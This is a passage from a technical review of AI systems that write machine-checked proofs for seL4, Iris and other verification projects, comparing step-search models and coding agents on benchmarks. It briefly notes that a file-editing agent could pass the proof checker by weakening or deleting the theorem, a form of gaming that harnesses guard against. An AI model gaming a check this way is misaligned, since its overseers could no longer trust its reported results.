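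A score also depends on more than the model. PROMISE did better with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4.1, a much newer and more capable model. Ahn and colleagues suspect that their detailed prompt restricted GPT-4.1 to a narrower approach than it would otherwise have used. Even if they are wrong about the cause, it would be a mistake to rank models by these scores.

### Short proofs dominate the average

Most seL4 lemmas have short proofs. In FVELER, 12,089 of the 29,304 lemmas take one step, and another 12,957 take between two and ten. The average success rate therefore mostly reflects performance on short proofs.

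In the test by He and colleagues, 393 theorems, about 14% of the total, had human proofs of more than ten lines. Their system proved around 20% of these, or some 80 theorems. It proved about 2,090 of the roughly 2,400 theorems with shorter proofs, or 87%. The reported 77.6% is a weighted average of these two rates, so the same system would score about 54% if half the theorems had long proofs.

AutoReal's successes are also short. Its 341 accepted proofs contain 670 steps in total, or just under two each.

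A rate of 20% on long proofs is still progress. GPT-4 proved almost none of the Selene theorems whose proofs run seven to twenty lines, and the long proofs in He and colleagues' study start at the length where many of those end. But a team with a long theorem to prove should plan around the 20% rate rather than the average.

### Theorems are not effort

The success rate counts a one-line lemma and a hundred-line theorem equally, although the theorem takes a human author far more work. He et al. therefore also report line coverage, the share of all human proof lines that belong to theorems the system proved, which is 36.2%.

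The 2,167 proved theorems are 77.6% of all the theorems, but their human proofs have only 6,235 lines. If that is 36.2% of the lines in all the human proofs, the total is about 17,220, which leaves roughly 10,990 lines for the 625 theorems without a machine proof.

| | Theorems | Average lines in the human proof | Total lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved by the system | 2,167 (77.6%) | 2.9 | 6,235 (36.2%) |
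| Not proved | 625 (22.4%) | 17.6 | about 10,990 (63.8%) |
| All | 2,792 | 6.2 | about 17,220 |

A typical theorem that the system failed to prove had a human proof six times as long as that of a typical theorem it proved. Much of the remaining work is in the roughly 310 unproved theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. These would account for more than two-fifths of the proof lines for all unproved theorems, even if every other unproved theorem had a full ten-line proof.

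Lines are also an imperfect measure of effort, since a single line can take an afternoon to work out. But *Productivity for Proof Engineering* (Staples et al., 2014) found that effort rises in proportion to the length of a proof, so line coverage is a much better guide to labour saved than the number of theorems proved. The system's lead over Sledgehammer is also larger in relative terms when measured in lines. Sledgehammer's successes covered 15.0% of the lines, so the full system covered 2.4 times as many lines, compared with 1.9 times as many theorems.

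He and colleagues also give a far more generous estimate, that their system cuts expert proof-writing by 79.8%. To obtain it, they simulated a collaboration in which the system receives the opening lines of the human proof and tries to finish it. If it needs the first three lines of a ten-line proof, the saving for that theorem is 0.7. The average saving is

η = Σ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)(1 − σᵢ), starting from p₀ = 0,

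where σᵢ is the share of the human proof that the system receives and pᵢ is the share of theorems that it can then finish. The shares supplied run from 0% to 90% in steps of ten points.

The calculation is correct, but it adds little to the success rate. Theorems that the system proved with no human lines contribute 77.6 of the 79.8 points, and human help adds only 2.2. Every theorem again has the same weight, however long its proof. Even with the first nine-tenths of the human proof, the system failed to finish 14% of the theorems. The simulation also favors the system, because the opening lines come from a proof that is known to work. A person starting a new proof may well write three opening lines that don't lead to a proof.

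In their preprint, He and colleagues gave the saving as 71.1%. Their formula multiplied by σᵢ, the share supplied, instead of by the share saved, and it gives about 6% when applied to the published completion rates. The conference version corrects the formula, which then gives 79.8%.

### Could the models have memorised the proofs?

The seL4 proofs have been public since 2014, so any recent model's general training data may include them. Excluding a theorem from the model's additional training on seL4 does not rule this out.

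He and colleagues looked for signs of copying by comparing each generated proof with the human one on two measures. Sequence similarity depends on how many edits would turn one proof into the other. Jaccard similarity divides the number of elements that two proofs share by the number that appear in either. Both were low and fell as the human proofs grew longer. Among theorems with one- or two-line proofs, where there are few ways to write an answer, 16.7% of the generated proofs were identical to the original. He and colleagues argue that a model reciting from memory would stay close to the original at every length.

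This is good evidence against word-for-word recitation but weaker evidence against subtler kinds of memory. A search that builds a proof one step at a time has more chances to depart from the original as the proof gets longer, so similarity would probably fall even if the model remembered many of the steps. Comparing a proof only with the current human version would also miss a proof copied from an older version of l4v or adapted from a neighbouring lemma. A model can also remember that a useful lemma exists without remembering the proof that uses it. That knowledge helps in l4v but not in a new project, where the lemma has a different name or nobody has written it yet.

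Other results are evidence against simple recall of proofs. The base models proved almost nothing when they used the same search without the extra training on seL4. The trained model also proved 69.8% of the "test-hard" theorems, which come from sessions that were not in that training. Sledgehammer proved 40.9% of them.

Outside seL4, the system's lead over Sledgehammer varied by project. It proved 65% of the theorems in a formal model of x86 machine code, about twice Sledgehammer's 33%. The lead was smaller in a project on floating-point arithmetic (58% against 48%) and in one on verified logic solvers (55% against 48%). He and colleagues point out that these two subjects suit Sledgehammer unusually well, which probably explains part of the difference. Some of the system's advantage on seL4 probably also comes from having learned that project's conventions and vocabulary.

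A cleaner test would use theorems whose proofs appeared only after a model's training data ended. The last parts of seL4's mixed-criticality proof, which Proofcraft announced in June 2026, could provide such theorems for testing older models.

### Defective tasks

Some failures may be due to flaws in the test, such as the 23 of 241 validation failures for which He and colleagues found a counterexample.

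If 9.5% of all 625 failures were defective, removing them would raise the success rate only slightly, from 77.6% to about 79%. The theorems already excluded as invalid matter more, because counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 71%. Defects could therefore shift the result by several percentage points, but they cannot explain the sharp drop in success on long proofs.

### A true statement and a finished library

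Apart from such defects, every theorem in these tests is true, and Isabelle has already accepted a proof of it. An engineer verifying new code doesn't know in advance that a theorem is true, and bugs forced many changes to seL4's own specifications during the first refinement proof. When a proof search fails on new code, the theorem may be hard to prove, it may be false, or the code may be wrong. Counterexample tools settle only some of these cases. The success rates don't measure how well a system would help with the rest, because the tests contain false statements only by accident.

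The tests also give the model a library that people built with these proofs in mind. The human proof of `cap_swap_valid_objs` takes only three steps because somebody had already seen the need for `set_cap_valid_objs`, stated it correctly and proved it. Choosing such intermediate lemmas is a large part of verification, and in each test people have already done it before the model starts. In AutoReal's tests, the model also receives a selection of the relevant facts.

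*SeVerus* (2026) tests AI agents without this support by taking verified Rust projects and removing more and more of the proofs around a target theorem. As more was removed, success fell and costs rose for all three agents tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rebuilt the entire proof on three small projects. On a larger one, NRKernel, it rebuilt 47 of 153 lemmas, and on Anvil, which has 655 lemmas, it proved the target only when it had almost the whole surrounding proof. The counts for the larger projects are lower bounds because the benchmark samples its tasks, and Rust tools differ too much from Isabelle for the success rates to apply to seL4. But GPT-6 Sol is far more capable than any model in the table of seL4 results, and it still depended heavily on existing lemmas on the larger projects.

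## Generating a proof by searching over single steps

The system developed by He and colleagues, which proved 77.6% of its seL4 theorems, generates each proof one step at a time. A small language model suggests the next step, the system runs it in Isabelle, and the model uses the resulting proof state to suggest another. When several suggestions work, the system keeps them all and continues from the most promising.

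Searching over single steps avoids much of the trouble that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had with `cap_swap_valid_objs`. seL4's proof scripts list tactics but not the goals those tactics leave behind, so a model that writes a whole script has to predict how Isabelle will respond to every line, while a model that searches step by step can read each response. A made-up lemma name also wastes only one candidate step in a search, whereas it would break a complete script.

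### Training a small model on proof states

He and colleagues replayed the human proofs of FVELER's 26,081 training theorems and recorded the proof state before each step. This gave them 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the step a person took there, about seven per theorem. For example, the three-step proof of `cap_swap_valid_objs` gives three pairs, the first of which contains the initial proof state and the step that unfolds `cap_swap`.

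They trained two small models on these pairs, Qwen3-1.7B and Mistral-7B. The prompt contains only the current proof state, without the earlier steps or a list of available lemmas. They argue that the next step depends only on the present state, which is a fair description of what Isabelle will accept. But a proof state doesn't list the thousands of lemmas that a step could cite, so the model has to produce their names from memory, which turned out to be its main weakness.

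### One round of the search

Isabelle normally processes a proof from top to bottom, while a search has to go back to earlier states and try something else. He and colleagues therefore wrote an interface that can copy a proof state, set it aside and restore it later. The search starts from the theorem's initial state and repeats this round:

1. Select up to five unexplored states with the highest scores.
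2. Ask the model for 128 candidate steps for each state, with enough randomness to get a varied set.
3. Run every candidate in Isabelle.
4. Repair the candidates that Isabelle rejects, and run the repaired versions.
5. If any new state has no goals left, return the steps that led to it as the proof.
6. Discard new states that have a counterexample or duplicate an existing state.
7. Score the remaining states and add them to the tree.

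If the budget runs out, the system passes the 16 highest-scoring states to Sledgehammer, with a time limit of 60 seconds. Calling Sledgehammer at every state would take too long, but calling it at the end is worthwhile because the search may have reduced a hard theorem to goals that automatic provers can handle.

The repairs follow fixed rules. If a tactic doesn't fit the goal, the system keeps the lemmas cited in the step and tries them with the dozen or so tactics most common in the training proofs. If a step cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the system takes the 128 facts that Sledgehammer's relevance filter ranks highest for the goal and substitutes the few whose names are closest in spelling. This helps when the model gets a name slightly wrong, but much less when the right lemma has an entirely different name.

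Two Isabelle tools look for counterexamples. QuickCheck tries random values, and Nitpick searches systematically for a small case in which the goal is false. To find duplicates, the system turns two proof states into theorems and checks whether each follows directly from the other. For a theorem about overflow in signed machine words, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples, which left about 2,250 to explore.

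A faulty filter might discard the only route to a proof, but it can't get a false theorem past Isabelle's proof checker.

### Ranking the states that survive

The score of a state reflects how confident the model was in the steps that led there. The formula comes from *BFS-Prover* by Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), a system that searches for proofs of competition mathematics problems in Lean:

score(s_L) = [log p(a₀ | s₀) + log p(a₁ | s₁) + … + log p(a_{L−1} | s_{L−1})] / L^α

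Here s₀ is the initial state, a_t is the step taken at state s_t, and p(a_t | s_t) is the probability the model assigned to that step. L is the number of steps from the initial state to s_L. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

The denominator corrects a bias against long proofs. With α = 0, it equals 1, and the score is the sum of the log probabilities, which falls with every step, even a likely one. A path of 29 steps, each with a probability of 0.8, has a combined probability of 0.8²⁹, or about 0.0015, so the search would try an opening step with a probability of only 0.002 before it reached the end of this path. With α = 1, the score is the average log probability per step, so the 29-step path scores −0.22 at every depth, well above the unlikely opening step's −6.2.

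He and colleagues use α = 1. This makes the score an average, which doesn't penalise length, so a long run of safe but useless steps can stay near the top of the ranking. Xin and colleagues treat α as adjustable between 0 and 1, and set it to 0 when collecting proofs for training. He and colleagues report no tests of other values on seL4.

### A small search by hand

Here is a theorem about a program with one test and one assignment, again on whole numbers:

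{x ≤ 10}  if x < 10 then x := x + 1  {x ≤ 10}

Suppose the model proposes four steps instead of 128, and the system expands one state at a time. The probabilities are illustrative.

- The tactic `wp` (probability 0.5) removes the program and leaves an arithmetic goal: assuming x ≤ 10, show that x + 1 ≤ 10 if x < 10, and that x ≤ 10 otherwise. Call this state A.
- A case split on x < 10 (0.2) leaves two goals that still contain the program. Call this state B.
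- A rule that handles the two branches separately but drops the test (0.15) leaves the goal {x ≤ 10} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10}. QuickCheck finds the counterexample x = 10, and the system discards the state.
- A step that cites the lemma `assign_bounds` (0.05) fails because no such lemma exists. The repair substitutes `assign_bound`, which does exist, and the step now runs. But it leads to the same goal as state A, so the system discards the result as a duplicate.

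State A has the better score, so the system expands it. The model proposes splitting the arithmetic goal into its two parts, with a probability of 0.3, which gives state C. Now the system must choose between B and C:

| State | Steps from the start | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| C | 2 | −1.90 | −0.95 |

With α = 1, the search continues from C instead of going back to B, as it would with α = 0. At C, the model proposes an arithmetic tactic that proves both remaining goals. The finished proof has three steps, and the system never calls Sledgehammer.

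### What each part contributes

To see which parts of the system matter, He and colleagues built it up around an off-the-shelf model, DeepSeek v3.2, and tested it on 200 randomly chosen theorems. They used only 200 because searching through a paid service cost about $4.10 per theorem.

| System | Proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 alone | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek with tree search | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek with tree search and retrieval | 33.0% |
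| DeepSeek with tree search, retrieval and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| Small trained model with tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

Retrieval here means adding the statements of possibly relevant lemmas and similar steps from the training proofs to the prompt. It brought the largest gain, 20.5 percentage points, and Sledgehammer added another 19. Search alone helped much less. Even with retrieval, DeepSeek proved a smaller share of the sample than the 40.3% of the full test set that Sledgehammer proves by itself.

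The trained model reached 70.0% without retrieval, although it is far smaller than DeepSeek. He and colleagues don't report results for a trained model with retrieval, which might do better. They also don't say which of their two models this row describes, but 70.0% is close to the smaller one's 70.4% on the full test set.

A separate experiment left out Sledgehammer and varied only the training. Training on seL4 raised the share of theorems proved from 0.0% to 59.8% for Mistral-7B and from 0.1% to 57.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. Although Mistral has about four times as many parameters, the extra size made little difference for single steps.

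Step repair helps mostly when the model suggests no valid steps. This happened with the first suggestions for 77 theorems, and repair led to proofs of 19 of them (24.7%). In a broader group of 220 theorems, where fewer than 5% of the suggestions were valid, repair led to 26 proofs. If these groups come from the full test set of 2,792 theorems, repair raises the overall success rate by about one percentage point.

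According to He and colleagues, counterexample filtering saves time but doesn't directly raise the success rate. The system found an average of 1.3 counterexamples per theorem, or 11.1 in searches that found any. The ratio of these averages suggests that only about one search in eight or nine found a counterexample, so the 52.3% in the overflow example is unusual.

### Slow proofs and long proofs

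The system finds most of its proofs quickly, but a slow minority raises the mean to 139.1 minutes. The published times imply that proofs that took over two hours averaged more than ten hours each. The tests ran on a server with a 96-core processor and six high-end graphics processors, so the long searches are expensive to run.

Two of the successful searches show what the system's proofs look like. The lemma `same_object_as_commute` states that a test of whether two capabilities refer to the same object gives the same result in either order. The human proof reduces the equation to a one-way implication and finishes with a single call to a general-purpose tactic. The search explored seven ways to break up the goal before it settled on the model's proposal to split it into cases by the kind of capability. Simplification then left a few cases, and Sledgehammer found a short proof for each.

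The other theorem, `hv_inv_ex`, states that any property that holds before seL4's virtual-memory fault handler runs still holds if the handler exits through its exception path. The one-line human proof splits on the type of fault and calls a composite tactic with five lemmas, each showing that a small operation, such as reading a fault register, preserves the property.

The system wrote a 29-step proof without using any of those lemmas or Sledgehammer. It unfolded the definitions of the small operations and worked through three similar branches, one for each register. The model supplied an intermediate condition at four points to keep the goals manageable.

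This is good evidence that the search can build a long argument from basic facts when it misses the shortcut. A maintainer would still prefer the human proof. The 29-step version depends on how the register operations work internally, so a change to one of their definitions could break it. It also uses variable names that Isabelle generates, such as `aa` and `ba`, which may change when someone edits an earlier step. Maintenance is a large part of the work on l4v, and the success rate doesn't measure how easy a proof is to maintain.

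### How the search fails

He and colleagues logged 7.77 million attempted steps, about 32,000 per theorem, for the 241 theorems in the validation set that the system failed to prove. Isabelle rejected 69.8% of them. Of the rejected steps, 61.1% cited something that doesn't exist, almost always a fact and occasionally a method or constant. Another 17.9% applied a real tactic to a goal it didn't fit. Nonexistent facts account for 42% of all attempted steps.

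The bare prompt is a likely cause. seL4's lemma names follow regular patterns, so a model can easily produce a plausible name for a lemma that doesn't exist. The gain from retrieval in the DeepSeek experiment also suggests that a model does better when it can look names up.

Another remedy is to train on the mistakes. Xin and colleagues take a proof state from a successful Lean proof, pair the step that worked with one that Lean rejected, and train the model to prefer the working step. They also retrain the model on proofs it finds in its own searches, after removing the easy problems. The average length of those proofs rose from 10.2 steps in one round to 16.7 in a later one. He and colleagues trained only on human proofs and mention training on the system's own proofs as future work.

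In the other two test sets, only 3.7% of failed searches stopped within ten steps, while about 72% went beyond 30 and 32% beyond 60. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the searches were making real progress but ran out of budget.

Depth alone is weak evidence of progress, though. Based on the published line counts, human proofs of the theorems the search failed to prove average roughly 16 to 18 lines, depending on which count of failures is right. Most of the failed searches took more steps than that without finishing. Some probably took steps that rearranged the goal without making it easier, which the averaged score does little to discourage. A larger search budget would help in some of these cases, but others need a better plan.

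He and colleagues also conclude that the remaining goals are beyond Sledgehammer's reach, because it closed none of the 241 validation failures. But any theorem whose proof Sledgehammer finished would have counted as a success, so this result is little evidence of how hard the remaining goals are.

### AutoReal: a whole proof with explanations

AutoReal does not use search. To avoid the overhead of running Isabelle after every step, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B model to write the entire proof in one pass, explaining each step as it goes. The explanations are meant to substitute for the proof states, which the model can't access.

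To build the training data, Zhang and colleagues went through the recorded human proofs one step at a time. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B the lemma, the step, and the proof states before and after it, and asked it to explain briefly what the step did and why. For example, one step splits a proof on whether two numbers are equal, and its explanation describes the two cases and what remains to prove. This produced about 200,000 explained steps. They then trained the same base model to write complete proofs with an explanation after each step.

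The model receives the theorem and the relevant definitions and lemmas, then writes a complete proof. Isabelle checks the proof, and if it fails, the model starts again from the beginning. Each attempt takes much less computation than a search, but a failed one leaves no partial proof to continue from.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two ingredients on 105 theorems about seL4's invariants:

| Model | Without supplied facts | With supplied facts |
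|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 proved | 6 proved |
| After training | 24 proved | 57 proved |

With the facts, the untrained model proved only five more theorems, while the trained one proved 33 more, so the model had to learn how to use them. The experiment doesn't show that the explanations matter, because it didn't test a model trained on the same proofs without them. Some or all of the benefit of training could come from exposure to seL4's proofs alone.

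The explanations are also supposed to help people review the proofs, but Isabelle doesn't check them, so a valid proof can include false ones. Zhang and colleagues checked all 670 steps of the accepted proofs and found inaccurate explanations for 94 (14%). Of these, 84 were for `done`, where there is almost nothing to explain.

The evidence that explanations help with failed proofs is weaker. It is one example in which the comments point out where the attempt went wrong. But those comments also mention that the attempt failed, which the model couldn't have known while writing the proof. They look like a diagnosis written afterward, so an engineer using AutoReal shouldn't expect comments like these.

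### PROMISE: the structure of earlier proofs

PROMISE searches step by step, but with an off-the-shelf model and no additional training. Ahn and colleagues observed that proof engineers often reuse the outline of an earlier argument even when the lemmas are different. So they replayed seL4's proofs and stored 72,749 intermediate goals, each with the steps that remained in its proof.

During a search, PROMISE finds the 30 stored goals most similar in structure to the current one. It then reorders them by

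0.55 × structural similarity + 0.35 × goal similarity + 0.10 × shared constants

where goal similarity compares the current goal with the initial goal of the stored proof. In one search, the lemma `not_empty_lc` ranked third on structure, with 0.43, but had little else in common with the goal. Its combined score was 0.31, and it fell to fourteenth place. Another lemma, `get_ipc_buffer_words`, had a structural score of only 0.34 but a goal similarity of 0.82. Its combined score of 0.48 moved it from eighth place to third.

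PROMISE keeps the best eight and replaces the lemma names in their remaining steps with blanks. This gives the model templates, such as splitting into cases and then simplifying with some definition. A separate lookup, which includes a query to the running Isabelle session, finds real lemmas and definitions to fill the blanks. Before running candidates, the system rejects most of those that use other names, which addresses the main cause of wasted steps in the search by He and colleagues.

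The two systems also rank proof states differently. Where He and colleagues rely on the model's confidence, PROMISE mostly counts the remaining goals:

score = −k − 0.01L + 0.25Δ + b

Here k is the number of goals left, L is the length of the proof so far, Δ is the number of goals that the latest step removed, and b is a small bonus for less-used tactics. The formula rewards steps that remove goals, but it penalises a step that turns one hard goal into seven easy ones. The case split that opened the proof of `same_object_as_commute` would therefore rank low. PROMISE also stops after at most 12 rounds, usually of one or two tactics each, so it would have difficulty finding a proof as long as the 29-step proof of `hv_inv_ex`.

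Ahn and colleagues rebuilt Rango, a Rocq system that finds similar proofs by keywords, for Isabelle and compared it with PROMISE. With the same 7B model, PROMISE proved 77 of the 100 theorems with one-line human proofs, and Rango proved 57. On theorems with proofs of two to six lines, PROMISE proved 36 and Rango 21. With GPT-4.1, Rango proved 35 of these longer theorems and PROMISE 33. The systems differ in their prompts, name lookup and ranking as well as in how they find similar proofs, so the comparison can't show how much the structural matching contributes. Near-duplicate theorems in l4v may also account for some of PROMISE's advantage.

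Still, PROMISE changes how we should interpret the near-zero results for models without extra training on seL4. Its 7B model had no such training and proved over half of the PROMISE test set, while the untrained Mistral-7B of He and colleagues proved nothing. The models and theorems differ, but the gap is so wide that the prompt probably explains much of it. A small model needs knowledge of the library, which can come from either training or lookup.

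### When to run a small model locally

Confidential code is the clearest reason to use a local model. A proof state contains parts of the specification, names of internal data structures, and conditions the code relies on, and a search sends the model many of these states. An organisation that can't share this material with an outside company has to run the model on its own hardware. If it trains the model on confidential proofs, it should protect the trained model too, because the model may reproduce parts of them.

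An organisation with enough hardware can also preserve confidentiality by running a large open-weight model. But small models are cheap and fast enough to generate and score huge numbers of candidates, which is why He and colleagues chose them. At $4.10 per theorem, a search through a paid service for all 2,792 test theorems would cost over $11,000, and l4v contains many times more theorems than the test set.

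A small model is most useful when a project already has many proofs in a consistent style and needs many more short ones. If the project is still changing, lookup has an advantage over training, because PROMISE can check which names exist in the current version of the library, while a trained model may keep suggesting lemmas that the maintainers have renamed or removed.

A small model working alone is poorly suited to long proofs. He and colleagues suggest that a frontier model could plan such a proof and divide it into smaller goals, while the small model searches for the individual steps. They haven't tested this, and for confidential code it would work only if the organisation could also run the larger model privately.

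## Generating a proof with a general-purpose coding agent

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex is a frontier model set up for everyday software engineering, with access to files and command-line tools. Given a theorem and the repository it belongs to, the agent plans the argument, writes a whole proof, runs the proof assistant and revises the proof until it passes. The agent chooses both which part of the proof to work on and which steps to try, whereas in step search a fixed program chooses the proof state and the model only suggests steps. The agent can also read definitions, look up lemmas or add a helper lemma.

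### One cycle, step by step

The theorem `cap_swap_valid_objs`, which GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to prove even with Isabelle's error messages, makes a convenient illustration. With an agent, the work might go like this:

1. The agent opens the theory file and reads the statement, the definition of `cap_swap` and the lemmas above it.
2. It searches the repository for similar theorems, such as proofs that other operations preserve `valid_objs`, and reads how people proved them.
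3. It writes a complete proof into the file: unfold `cap_swap`, then apply `wp` and `simp` repeatedly.
4. The surrounding software runs Isabelle and returns the line that failed, the error message and the goals still open there. In this case, `wp` would probably have stopped at an operation that stores a capability.
5. The agent works out what kind of failure this is. If a fact is missing, it searches for one, and here it would find `set_cap_valid_objs`. If the goal is too big, it can state a helper lemma with "sorry" in place of a proof and come back to it later. If the goal is false, an earlier step or the theorem itself must be wrong.
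6. It edits the proof and submits it again, until Isabelle accepts it or the budget runs out.

Logs of real runs show much the same behaviour. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system in which Claude Code writes Rocq proofs. The agent typically started by looking for similar lemmas and adapting their proofs. It also chose when to split a goal and when to give up on an approach.

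### What the surrounding software must supply

The software around the agent, often called a harness, has to give precise feedback. Aria's harness runs the file through Rocq one proof step at a time and stops at the first failure. Suppose the last step in a proof of "P and Q implies Q and P" wrongly uses the assumption P to prove the goal Q. The harness gives the model the line that failed, Rocq's error message and the remaining goal, Q.

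Some tactics run forever without producing an error, so a single one could stall an unattended run. Aria stops any tactic after 300 seconds and reports the goal where the tactic got stuck.

The harness also controls how much of the earlier conversation the model sees. In Aria, every retry continues the same conversation, so the model can see its failed attempts. The conversation carries over to neighbouring lemmas, which often need similar ideas, but the harness starts a new one after at most six lemmas. Kan and colleagues found that a longer history makes the relevant material harder to find and slows the model down.

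Aria blocks the agent from running its own builds or deleting files, because one mistaken build command can leave stale compiled files that break every later attempt. An agent that can edit files can also pass the proof assistant's check by weakening or deleting the theorem, so the harness must check the theorem's statement as well as the proof.

Larger projects need a way to divide the work. When a team of agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, its software kept theorem statements and proofs in separate files to speed up compilation. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the software also stored a plain-language description of each statement so agents could find and reuse each other's results. The team finished in just under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens.

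### 2025: an expert as project manager

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* is an early account of this way of working. In it, a researcher at Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, describes trying in 2025 to formalise a 2009 research paper in Lean with Claude Code. The researcher had co-written the paper, which presents a Hoare logic for concurrent programs in which permissions limit what each thread may do.

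The agent started with an empty repository, the text of the paper and a technical report. It wrote a plan and worked through it one stage at a time, stating theorems first and proving them later. The researcher directed the work and wrote almost no Lean. About halfway through, he added a tool that let the agent query proof states and search the code, which made it noticeably better at proving theorems. A subscription of about $100 a month was enough for a state-of-the-art model, and each request took five to ten minutes.

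The result was 2,535 lines of Lean, about 1,232 of them proof, and it covered roughly half of the plan. The researcher thinks he would probably have finished sooner by hand.

The agent occasionally completed a large task on the first try, but more often it needed a few rounds of correction. It also got stuck fairly often, especially after a change to a basic definition that affected the whole project. The mistakes that took the most work to fix were rare. In these cases, the agent misunderstood a concept in a way that caused no error in Lean, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on those comments. Correcting these mistakes required an expert who understood the whole theory.

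The researcher trusted the theorems more than the definitions because Lean checks proofs but not whether a definition captures the intended idea. The definitions still needed expert review, and he estimates that they make up over 60% of the code, though his line counts suggest closer to half.

### Lemmas from C programs and the Linux kernel

AutoRocq, released as a preprint in November 2025, is an agent tested on lemmas from C code. It still builds a proof one tactic at a time, but the model chooses when to search the library. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, gave its model, GPT-4.1, five of Rocq's query commands, a tree showing the open and finished parts of the proof, Rocq's error messages, and a record of earlier successful proofs.

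Searching helped AutoRocq prove one of the lemmas, which says that if a whole number is from −9 to 10 and its square is at least 100, the number must be 10. The actual statement is harder to read because it also includes conditions about machine integers. AutoRocq searched for facts of the form "a product is at most another product" and found a library lemma for comparing squares. It tried 59 tactics, 48 of which failed, and completed the proof in 157 seconds. A Rocq expert took 20 minutes and wrote two helper lemmas.

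The main test consisted of 641 lemmas that the team generated from 131 small C programs. AutoRocq proved 198 of them (30.9%), and the best of five earlier systems proved about 179. The lemmas had no existing proofs. Some may be false, and therefore unprovable, because many depended on loop invariants that a language model had proposed and the team had checked only by testing. In these respects, the test is closer to new verification work than the seL4 benchmarks are.

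The team also tested AutoRocq on 60 lemmas about Linux kernel functions, such as `memmove`, which copies memory, and `strcpy`, which copies text. It proved 12, or 18 when it could also call CoqHammer, Rocq's counterpart to Sledgehammer. An earlier system, PALM, proved 10, all with heavy use of CoqHammer. Even 18 out of 60 is far from verified kernel code, since a function is verified only once every lemma about it is proved. Across all the experiments, a proof cost $1.22 on average.

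Tu and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and tested each version on 70 lemmas. The full system proved 31. Removing library search caused the biggest drop, to 21. Rango, which has a fixed retrieval method, proved only 8 with the same model, GPT-4.1, so the success rate varied almost fourfold depending on the software around the model.

### Spring 2026: longer proofs and better models

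GPT-4.1 was already an old model when AutoRocq's results appeared. In early 2026, experts began to report much longer proofs from newer models. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), from a Microsoft research group, describes expert-supervised agents that used Claude Opus 4.6 to write over 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks. The work covers about 50 textbook data structures and algorithms in F*, a programming language designed for verification.

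Another expert used the same model to prove part of CertiRocq, a verified compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the 7,800-line proof took about 96 hours, with little human involvement. The same expert had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. This is the most direct comparison with human effort, but it covers only one proof, and the earlier proof could have served as a template.

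A more systematic test followed in May. The CLEVER benchmark contains 161 short programming problems in Lean. For each, a system must turn an English description into a formal specification, prove that specification equivalent to a reference specification, write the program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, which had a 600-second limit, no system completed all four tasks on more than one problem.

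In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three agents on the benchmark: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. All three could query Lean, search its mathematical library, and use written instructions for proving theorems. Each agent had one attempt per task in each run, and time limits differed between agents.

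The agents found that the reference specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the benchmark's 161 problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Three more problems had defects elsewhere, leaving 78 on which an agent could fairly be asked to meet the reference specification.

| Agent | Programs proved against a sound reference | Programs proved against the agent's own valid specification |
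|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 70 of 78 (89.7%) | 151 of 157 (96.2%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 72 of 78 (92.3%) | 142 of 157 (90.4%) |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2.5 | 53 of 78 (67.9%) | 118 of 157 (75.2%) |

The last column is weaker evidence than the middle one because it combines two runs and relies on the agents' own judgments of whether a specification was valid. An earlier version of the study, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, covered only Claude Code and gave slightly different rates of 87.5% and 98.1%.

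For anyone verifying new code, the most useful result may be how the agents handled faulty statements. An agent could report that a task was impossible and explain why. While trying to prove programs correct, the three agents reported that the reference specification was faulty 44, 41 and 39 times, and they were right every time. But they caught only about half of the faulty references at this stage. In most of the other cases, they wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification.

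The programs are single functions like those in coding exercises. Sosso and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks use whole repositories, because CLEVER no longer distinguishes between the best agents.

### Aria: every lemma in a library

Aria, published in July 2026, was a test on a real library, Iris, which is a Rocq framework for proving concurrent programs correct with separation logic. Researchers have built many other verification projects on Iris. An expert can spend hours or days on one difficult Iris lemma because the proof must cover every way threads can interleave and share memory.

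Kan and colleagues removed the human-written proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to prove them again. The agent had the source files and installed libraries, but no internet access and no version history from which to recover the originals. It could retry each lemma up to 30 times. It proved all of them without human help after the run started.

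The team repeated the test on three other sets of lemmas. The first is part of RustBelt, a project that uses Iris to prove the safety of Rust's standard libraries, including `Arc`, `Mutex` and `RwLock`, which let threads share data. The second is reglang, a library about regular languages on which earlier systems had proved barely one theorem in eight. The third is an unfinished port of Iris to Lean.

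| Lemmas | Proved | Accepted at the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core, Rocq | 4,257 of 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Rust libraries, Rocq | 217 of 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, Rocq | 318 of 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Iris port, Lean | 72 of 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The Iris core took about 380 hours of model time, an average of 321 seconds per lemma, though the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. The Rust lemmas averaged 706 seconds. These times exclude the time Rocq spent checking. The team paid for a subscription rather than per use and gives no cost per lemma.

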